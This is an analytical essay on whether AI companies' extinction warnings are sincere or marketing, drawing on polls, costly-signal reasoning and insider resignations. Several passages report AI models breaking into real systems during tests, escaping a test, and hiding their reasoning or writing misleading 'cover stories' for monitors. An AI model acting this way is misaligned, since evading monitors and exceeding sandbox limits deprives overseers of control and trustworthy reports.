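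Amodei concedes a good deal to his critics when he argues for outside evaluators. The blogger Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He also says that people have accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture because it supports regulation, and answers that it has tried to put caution before speed and profit. That answer won't persuade anyone who already doubts the company. Findings from an evaluator that Anthropic could neither choose nor dismiss would be better evidence.

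Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues that Trump was foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf similarly wants the government to make more use of its existing powers, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. Neither writer concludes, as Sacks and Trump did, that the companies' self-interest is a reason to have no rules. Legislators could accept Anthropic's thresholds and list of dangers, and still let an agency that the company doesn't control choose the evaluators.

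## Weighing the consumer backlash

More Americans dislike AI than like it. This is a good reason to doubt that capability displays are marketing, but only if the dislike changes what people buy.

### The case against selling fear

The odds in Noah Smith's joke about the cursed microwave come from real estimates. Altman once put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 2%, and Amodei has repeatedly given a 25% chance that things go very badly. Smith calls these warnings the "less dumb" part of the sales pitch, because each company also says that its own version is safer than its competitors' and that regulation can reduce the danger. He expects that message to "probably play well with the public", but he considers it "a huge own goal" to tell people that AI will make them economically useless.

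Smith's essay is a weaker objection to the Mythos launch than its title suggests. He advises companies to talk about dangers that ordinary people already believe in, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a model that could break into computers, which is another danger of that kind.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport responds to an Anthropic report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control, and calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that a company should stop work and try to stop everyone else if it believes such warnings, and that otherwise it is exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich its shareholders.

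Smith gives the companies' answer to the first half of this dilemma, which is that if they stop, Elon Musk or the Chinese government will build the technology instead. This may be a bad reason to continue, but someone could sincerely believe it. The second half assumes that the warnings make money, so on the commercial question Newport is closer to Phillips than to Smith. A reader replied under his essay that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about the risks of their product and worked hard to hide them. That example suggests a company interested only in profit would be more likely to keep quiet.

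People who study brands object on purely commercial grounds. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*, the columnist Rob Walker imagines Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a warning that it might destroy attention spans or undermine democracy. Walker also finds the companies' ordinary advertising dull. While they were warning about their hacking tools, he received a ChatGPT email suggesting that he use it to write a polite text rescheduling a meeting.

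In April, Axios reported in *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* that growing scepticism had not changed what the chief executives were saying. It said they might regret this once they had public shareholders expecting growth every quarter.

### What the polls asked

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers, which can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while a random sample put the figure at 3%. The table shows four of his five surveys and the AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

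| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI's effect on their day-to-day lives | More harm than good: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Increased use of AI in daily life | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | AI's impact on the US over 10 years | Negative: 39% | Positive: 18% |
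| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Speed of AI development in the US | Too fast: 64% | Too slow: 8% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | AI's effect on society | Bad: 57% | Good: 42% |

The positive answers range from 8% to 42%, mostly because of the questions. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Ipsos offered no middle answer, so people with mixed feelings had to choose a side. Gallup also offered one in its May survey of 3,270 adults, and only 9% gave the positive answer. Someone who says that 9% of Americans are keen on AI and someone who says 42% may be describing the same public. But every survey found more negative answers than positive ones, and Pew's ratio of concerned to excited people has grown from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. (Pew worded its introduction slightly differently in 2021.)

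ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. This result gets less attention than the 57% who think AI harms society, but it is the most useful one for advertising because people buy chatbots for themselves. Counting all of the 57% as lost customers would overstate the loss.

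Many people who expect a catastrophe don't give it much thought. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

### Does the word "AI" put buyers off?

Experiments get closer to measuring buying behavior than opinion polls do. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) gave American adults descriptions of products and services that were identical except that some mentioned artificial intelligence. In one test, people who saw the term in a description of a smart television said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers traced the effect to lower emotional trust. The effect was stronger for purchases that people consider risky, such as medical devices and financial services.

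This supports Smith, but the participants only stated an intention and did not spend any money. They were also judging products in which AI was an extra feature. Shoppers may not want AI in a television for reasons that don't apply to people who open ChatGPT to use AI.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, because they were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe. Differences in how capable, ethical or threatening people considered AI did not explain the pattern. An awe-inspiring display could therefore attract customers who also find the technology worrying, as Phillips's argument requires. But the studies did not test announcements like the one for Mythos, so applying them to a restricted release is a guess.

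The Quinnipiac poll from March seems to show the opposite. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 44% were at least somewhat excited about it, compared with 12% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The results may not conflict, because people who feel well informed might not do well on a test of their knowledge, and people who already like AI have more reason to read about it.

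### What people do

More than a billion people use AI, and use in the United States grew while opinion worsened. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 51% of respondents had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and that the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% and daily use at work from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in four adults used chatbots every day by early 2026.

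*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

Part of the explanation may be that people use AI because they think they must. A 20-year-old student quoted by Axios felt that she had to learn it to compete for jobs, even where it conflicted with her ethics. An employee whose company has bought Claude may have no say in whether to use it. These people are customers for now, but they might leave quickly if they had a choice.

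One survey did find a decline in AI use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed mostly the same people before and after the Mythos launch. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. These changes are somewhat larger than sampling error would usually produce. Students on summer holiday could explain part of the fall, but almost-daily use also fell among people over 65, from 17% to 11%. This is the best behavioural evidence for a consumer backlash, though it comes from one panel and doesn't show why people used AI less.

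Downloads of Claude rose after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* cites Claude's rise to the top of Apple's chart as a sign that choosing competitive power over safety may not win over consumers. But at about that time, Anthropic had also loosened a safety policy, narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. So Claude's new users were probably rewarding Anthropic's public refusal rather than its whole safety record.

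This episode happened more than five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it doesn't show that frightening displays attract consumers. A chart position also doesn't show how many people downloaded the app, kept using it or paid for it. Boycotts are similarly limited as evidence about AI in general, because someone who cancels ChatGPT in protest and installs Claude has still chosen an AI chatbot.

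### Did the displays cause the dislike?

If AI executives helped create the public's dislike, as Platformer argued, and displays have a large effect on opinion, views of AI should have become noticeably worse after the Mythos launch. Several pollsters asked the same or nearly the same question before and after that date. The table compares Annenberg's two waves, the March poll with Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from September, and the February survey in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) with the AP-NORC result.

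| View | Before Mythos | After Mythos | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% | 53% | −2 |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% | 64% | +1 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 |

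Opposition to data centres is the only measure that changed by more than chance could easily explain. The Annenberg figures are the most reliable because 1,241 people took part in both waves. In that survey, the 95% confidence interval for the change in pessimism about AI's overall impact runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so a large increase is unlikely. The comparison of Pew with AP-NORC is the least exact because Pew also recorded 16% who weren't sure.

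Americans' opinion of AI had already worsened before the Mythos launch, so the launch can't have caused that decline. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by March 2026 the share had risen to 55%.

These comparisons test only one display, whereas Platformer's argument concerns a decade of warnings. They also can't detect an effect mainly among people who follow technology news, or one in which as many people were impressed as were frightened. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, compared with 65% for a risk to jobs and 33% for human extinction. Mythos may have helped put hacking at the top, but there is no comparable figure from before April.

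Some evidence from September suggests that warnings matter. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken within ten days of Amodei's essay calling for slower development. By then people could also have heard about the attack on Hugging Face, so concern could have risen because of the essay, the attack or the argument that followed.

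YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that politics affects how people respond to warnings. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups could hear the same warnings from chief executives, so the warnings alone don't explain why only liberals became more worried. YouGov draws its samples from volunteers, the method Roser avoided.

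### Jobs, bad output and data centres

Fear of job loss fits the timing of the backlash better than fear of Mythos does. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents overall. The second most common, at 56%, was that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking.

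This doesn't clear the companies of blame, because Amodei was warning loudly about job losses during that period. It also supports Smith's view that predictions of unemployment do more damage than predictions of extinction. But people can also learn about the risk to jobs from their employers, or by watching a chatbot do part of their work.

People also have practical complaints about AI products. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 28% had shared a video they later learned was AI-generated. In the Annenberg survey, 51% expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, and 69% expected it to harm privacy. Someone who keeps finding errors and fake videos has reason enough to dislike AI without seeing a display of its capabilities.

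Data centres have provoked the most effective opposition. Axios cites a CNBC count of 48 projects, worth over $150 billion, blocked or delayed in 2025. That total includes projects that were only delayed, and it predates Mythos. In April 2026, Maine moved forward with a statewide ban, and voters in a Missouri city removed half the council over a $6 billion project, which was then blocked. Platformer reports that someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

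People mostly give local reasons for opposing data centres. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac offered only these three reasons, so people who opposed a data centre because they feared AI could not say so.

RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* gives better evidence that money matters. It describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new local data centre and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 to respondents' monthly energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. The fall shows how much the bill matters even to people who don't object to AI. Annenberg's results support the same conclusion, since opposition to data centres rose by almost 12 points in a few months while expectations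 of AI in general hardly changed.

### Amodei's answer

In August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for part of the backlash, especially against data centres. Сизов (2026) reports in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* that Baker said Amodei had lost the argument over regulation and should become a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei replied that he had written roughly as much about the benefits as the risks.

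Willison (2026) reproduces the main part of the reply. Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem but denied that warnings about risks from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In his view, ordinary people have been suspicious of companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and AI is only the latest reason. He rejected the idea of "a glitzy marketing campaign", arguing that people now regard the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

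The polls support some of this. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Curing diseases was the most popular hope in Anthropic's survey. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about where more people expected AI to help (57%) than to harm (16%).

But decades-old distrust can't by itself explain an 11-point increase in pessimism within a year. Growing fear for jobs is a likely candidate for what changed. Distrust may also have made people more willing to believe bad news about AI, in which case Amodei and Baker would both be partly right. Amodei's explanation suits him because it doesn't blame him, and Baker's suits investors, who would like the head of a company about to sell shares to sound more optimistic.

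### Whose purchases the backlash affects

The backlash is a reasonable argument against displays of capability as consumer advertising. The argument is weaker than the polls first suggest, because half of Americans think AI is good for them and use has mostly grown. The backlash matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which has far fewer consumer users. A loss of consumer goodwill could explain OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn, but so could stronger competition.

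This evidence applies much less to other buyers. A bank that uses Mythos to search its own code doesn't have to mention AI to its customers, so the label effect that Cicek and colleagues found need not arise. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled between early April and July, while all these polls were unfavourable. In April OpenAI's revenue chief told staff that business demand through Amazon had been "frankly staggering". Public dislike may still have reduced both companies' sales, but evidently not enough to stop rapid growth.

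Several kinds of evidence would show that the dislike was spreading to businesses, governments or investors:

- Corporate buyers say that they cancelled or delayed a purchase because their own customers or staff objected to AI.
- Companies that sell mainly to the public adopt AI more slowly than similar companies that sell to other businesses.
- A developer has to turn away paying customers because local opposition stopped a data centre it was relying on.
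- Investors lower their valuation of a developer after a bad poll, a local ban or an election result, and give that as the reason.

Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which trust in businesses' use of AI fell after two years of gains, an early sign of backlash against businesses that use it. A retailer might respond by buying less AI, or by using just as much and talking about it less. The most serious threat to AI companies is that towns might refuse to host data centres, because consumer chatbots and business tools both depend on them.

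### Backlash and the demand for rules

If a company wanted regulation, public fear would help it. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

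So the unpopularity of AI can't refute the charge that companies use fear to obtain rules, since the alleged plan depends on frightening the public. But most Americans wanted more regulation before Mythos launched. In April 2025, 69% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and by March 2026, 74% thought so. Annenberg found no clear change after the launch.

A company also can't control what a frightened public asks for. A licensing system might suit large developers, but a ban on data centres would suit none of them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the laboratories were "in full panic" about public opinion, and that their worst case was both parties rushing to slow or stop AI before the election. This is evidence against the idea that the industry wanted the backlash, though one company could have welcomed it while the others panicked.

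### Did the companies change their tone?

Anthropic and OpenAI did soften their message on jobs. In April, just after the Mythos launch, Amodei repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis". That same month, OpenAI's revenue chief promised staff that "our positive message will win over time". Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had toned down his warning about white-collar work and now described AI as multiplying people's output. It also reported that Altman had changed his message in a similar way as both companies prepared to sell shares.

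They did not soften their warnings about loss of control, and both men were still asking for limits in November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading. Whatever the reason, the companies had ended up close to Smith's advice from March: they talked less about making people unemployable and kept asking for regulation of the larger dangers.

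## Testing whether the companies mean what they say

We can't tell from the wording of a warning about losing control of AI whether the company believes it, because a cynical company could publish the same text as a frightened one.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company which sincerely fears its technology would issue a warning with probability 0.9, and one which only wants to sell would issue it with probability 0.8. The warning then multiplies the odds that the company is sincere by:

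0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1

A reader who started at 50% would move to about 53%. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but ten from the same company would multiply them by less, because the same people usually write them for the same reasons.

Conduct is better evidence of sincerity when a sincere company is more likely to act that way than one that is merely selling. If a sincere company would take some action with probability 0.3 and a merely selling one with probability 0.03, seeing the action multiplies the odds of sincerity by 10, which raises a 50% probability to 91%. Not seeing it is only weak evidence against sincerity, because most sincere companies in this example wouldn't take the action either.

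### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that only someone who means it would find worthwhile. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $2 billion in sales and earns it publicity worth $500 million. The company loses $1.5 billion overall, so it will delay only if it values preventing harm from the model at more than that. But if the publicity is worth $3 billion, even a company that cares only about money will delay, so the delay doesn't show whether the company cares about preventing harm. The test depends on the cost and benefit the company expected when it acted.

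This is why people disagree about Anthropic's two best-known sacrifices. Anthropic lost little by withholding Mythos if it lacked the computers to serve everyone. Refusing the Pentagon's terms may have helped its reputation enough to make up for what it lost, as Schneier and Sanders argued, though Anthropic could not have known that when it refused.

Pausing a training run might be better evidence of sincerity, because customers don't see training and a pause has little advertising value. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, ABC News reports. Anthropic told Axios in November that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. A pause of a few days would prove much less than one of several months, so the length and cost of these delays matter more than the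 fact that they happened.

Other conduct counts against the companies' sincerity. In early 2026, Anthropic loosened its policy on delaying dangerous models, and critics also accuse it of quietly dropping earlier safety promises. A promise to hold back requires almost no sacrifice until a company has a dangerous model ready to sell. A company that weakens its promise at that point may never have meant it, or may have meant it and then become afraid of losing to a competitor, but the public gets the same protection either way.

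### What the founders said before they had companies

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in detail that the companies' warnings are sincere. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he considers the theories that AI companies warn of catastrophe to advertise, to distract from present harms or to capture regulators, and calls all of them "clearly false".

He relies partly on what the founders said when they had nothing to sell. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a 62-page debate about the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate instead. He proposed much the same thing in his September 2026 essay on slowing development.

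The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger to sell Claude. The podcast is slightly weaker evidence, because OpenAI already had researchers to recruit and donors to satisfy. Neither shows why Anthropic publicised a particular danger in 2026, since someone can hold a belief for years and later find that it helps their business.

Altman's warnings have been less consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence with his 2023 testimony to Congress in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the testimony, Altman listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns, but not extinction. Later that year he said in an interview that he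 didn't think we would all go extinct, and by September 2026 he was again calling his best models dangerous.

Altman may have changed his mind as the technology changed, or he may have told each audience what suited him. His testimony fits poorly with the theory that he uses fear to obtain regulation, because he didn't mention extinction to Congress, the obvious place to raise it. He signed the statement on extinction risk that same year, though, so he was not hiding the idea from the public.

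### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander also argues that experts with no stake in the companies are "just as concerned". His main evidence is a survey that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

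The answers depend on the question and on who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 survey, which gave each participant one of three versions of the extinction question. One covered future AI advances in general, one covered only humans failing to control AI, and one set a limit of 100 years. Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered the general version. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

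The organisers of a public event at Harvard put nearly the same question to their audience beforehand, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an evening about AI and extinction are not typical, and the gap shows how much a survey's participants can distort its results.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The percentages are therefore much better evidence of how worried the field is than of how large the risk is.

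Alexander's argument requires only that many people with nothing to sell are afraid of AI, and the survey supports that. It does not show that outsiders are as concerned as insiders, which would require asking both groups the same question. The insiders who spoke out in September 2026 gave estimates that were, if anything, more alarming, perhaps because they see unreleased models or because AI safety work attracts people who were already worried. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

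Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yann LeCun. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is not quite right for Hinton, who worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI. LeCun isn't worried, and he runs an AI company that Alexander says is worth $3 billion. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's fear because Amodei profits from AI should be equally suspicious of LeCun's lack of worry.

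Concern outside the companies shows that the danger is a serious subject, but it doesn't explain why a company publicises that danger. Doctors agree that too much sugar is bad for people, and an artificial sweetener company may still repeat their warning because it wants to sell sweetener.

### Employees who gave something up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although Alexander notes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. His refusal is close to a textbook costly signal because, whether or not he lost the money, he had to value speaking freely more than what he thought he was risking.

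Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." By 13 September his posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

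Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if the whole industry looked more powerful, but he had accused OpenAI as well. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected a race to force companies to do so. His resignation is therefore strong evidence that he was afraid, but not of any particular wrongdoing by Anthropic.

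Coxon's sacrifice is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's own motives, because he made it and the company didn't. His account of his superiors is more useful. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote him as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If the alarm were a sales pitch, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private.

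Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads related work there, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both still worked for Anthropic, so they gave up less by speaking out than Coxon did. But a company trying to reassure a bank's security chief would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan. Hall (2026) remarks in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply.

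Anthropic's account of its accidents also became more alarming over time. Hall reports that in July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. At first it mostly blamed its operations, but in September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. A company that wanted its models to sound frightening would probably have started with the second explanation.

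Anthropic's response to Coxon is harder to interpret. According to paddo, Amodei said that he and Coxon agreed far more than they disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. ABC News reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders. A sincere chief executive who thought his competitors would never stop might have responded as Amodei did, but so might one who saw a chance to promote his company.

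In October, Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing that humans would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. According to 高, in *AI风险吹哨人”作证*, a Chinese news report on the hearing, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, and their policy executives appeared by video link. A company eager to spread fear or to bring in outside control should have welcomed the invitation. The companies may prefer to give their warnings on their own terms. They also had a reason to be wary, because the city was considering a rule against selling AI systems there without an outside expert's review.

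### What staff reportedly feared in November

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release some of their internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

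Anonymous sources don't become famous, and an employee who says that a model may never be safe to release is also warning investors that it may never be sold. But many employees own shares, and the report made the unreleased models sound extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic's share price rose sharply in the week after the report, largely because of the rumours about encryption.

Some of these sources contradicted Marks. They said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Both accounts could be true if, among senior researchers, junior researchers and executives, senior researchers are the most worried and executives the least, or if the two companies differ. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs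 us", which is a promise to send a costly signal in the future.

Many employees had already signed a milder statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed it in July included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Signing required little sacrifice, since the statement asked for the ability to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. The number of signatures is still some evidence of sincerity, because more than a thousand people at competing companies would find it hard to keep a shared pretence secret.

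Former employees would be best placed to expose such a pretence. Kokotajlo and Coxon both publicly attacked their former employers but said the fear was real. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment nonprofit, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

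### Companies that did not sound the alarm

If frightening people were a good way to sell AI, we might expect every AI company to do it, but Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have prospered while their leaders played down the fears. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the way AI works to the way a microwave oven does. Some people who make this argument also count Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that didn't raise alarms, but Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade.

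The comparison is weaker than it seems because these companies had other things to sell. Meta paid for its AI research with advertising revenue, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, neither had to convince investors that future AI systems would justify years of losses. Meta also let anyone download its models for free, which would have looked reckless if it had called them potentially deadly. A tactic that suits a specialist developer might therefore be useless to Meta.

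Meta's behaviour is better evidence on regulation. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Zuckerberg evidently expected such warnings to lead to unwelcome rules, which fits the large companies' later lobbying against state laws.

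### Two objections about what the alarm leaves out

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies had gone back to discussing existential risk and were giving less priority to "safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which she said was already helping to kill people. ABC News says that talking about extinction also lets the companies avoid discussing mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres.

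Shoker's objection concerns what the companies choose to discuss, so it would stand even if they believed every word of their warnings. It applies less well to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and disclosed its own hacking incidents, while OpenAI signed a classified deal. Worry about extinction also hasn't displaced the public's other concerns, since Americans in the October Ipsos poll were more likely to see a high risk to jobs than a high risk of extinction.

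The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, objects that talk of extinction credits text-generating software with powers and purposes it doesn't have, and so hides the responsibility of the people who build and deploy it. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reply to her first point, because a program doesn't need a mind to break into a company's computers. Her second point is still reasonable, since OpenAI's staff designed the test that the models escaped from. But she objects mainly to the content of the warnings, and the companies could be sincerely mistaken about their own machines.

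### Mixed motives

Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that AI companies made up the danger, but not the claim that they make use of it. He is too quick to call both claims "clearly false."

In testimony to Canada's Parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that concerns about AI are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old. But he thought chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. In his view, they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they would like somebody to stop the race but don't believe anyone can. He also said they want to make a lot of money and expect someone else to build the technology if they don't.

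That last belief is convenient, because it lets people keep earning a fortune from something they fear, though it could also be true. People often come to believe what benefits them financially without meaning to deceive anyone, so money may have influenced even a sincere belief.

People within a company also want different things, so it would be misleading to attribute a single motive to OpenAI. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of a 2017 presentation there by Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired. Hedley explained how a coalition of AI laboratories might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

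A more useful test is which decisions the company would have made differently if it had nothing to sell. For example, Anthropic may have withheld Mythos for fear of misuse but published a price list the same day for commercial reasons.

A company could mean everything it says and still be unsafe to trust with the technology. Kokotajlo told the New York hearing that he would not trust AI companies to control very powerful systems, because their leaders might use that control to become dictators or oligarchs.

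### Why motive does not settle the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think that arguments about executives' schemes are mostly irrelevant. They write that if discussing danger is profitable, "that doesn’t affect whether the danger is real", and that the same holds if it is unprofitable. In their view, finding out whether AI is dangerous requires studying how very capable machines would behave.

A company's motives don't settle whether its warnings are true, since it can be sincerely mistaken or cynically advertise a real danger. But motives do affect how far we should trust evidence we can't examine. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models, yet they concede that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". For now, the public has only the insiders' accounts of what those models did in private tests.

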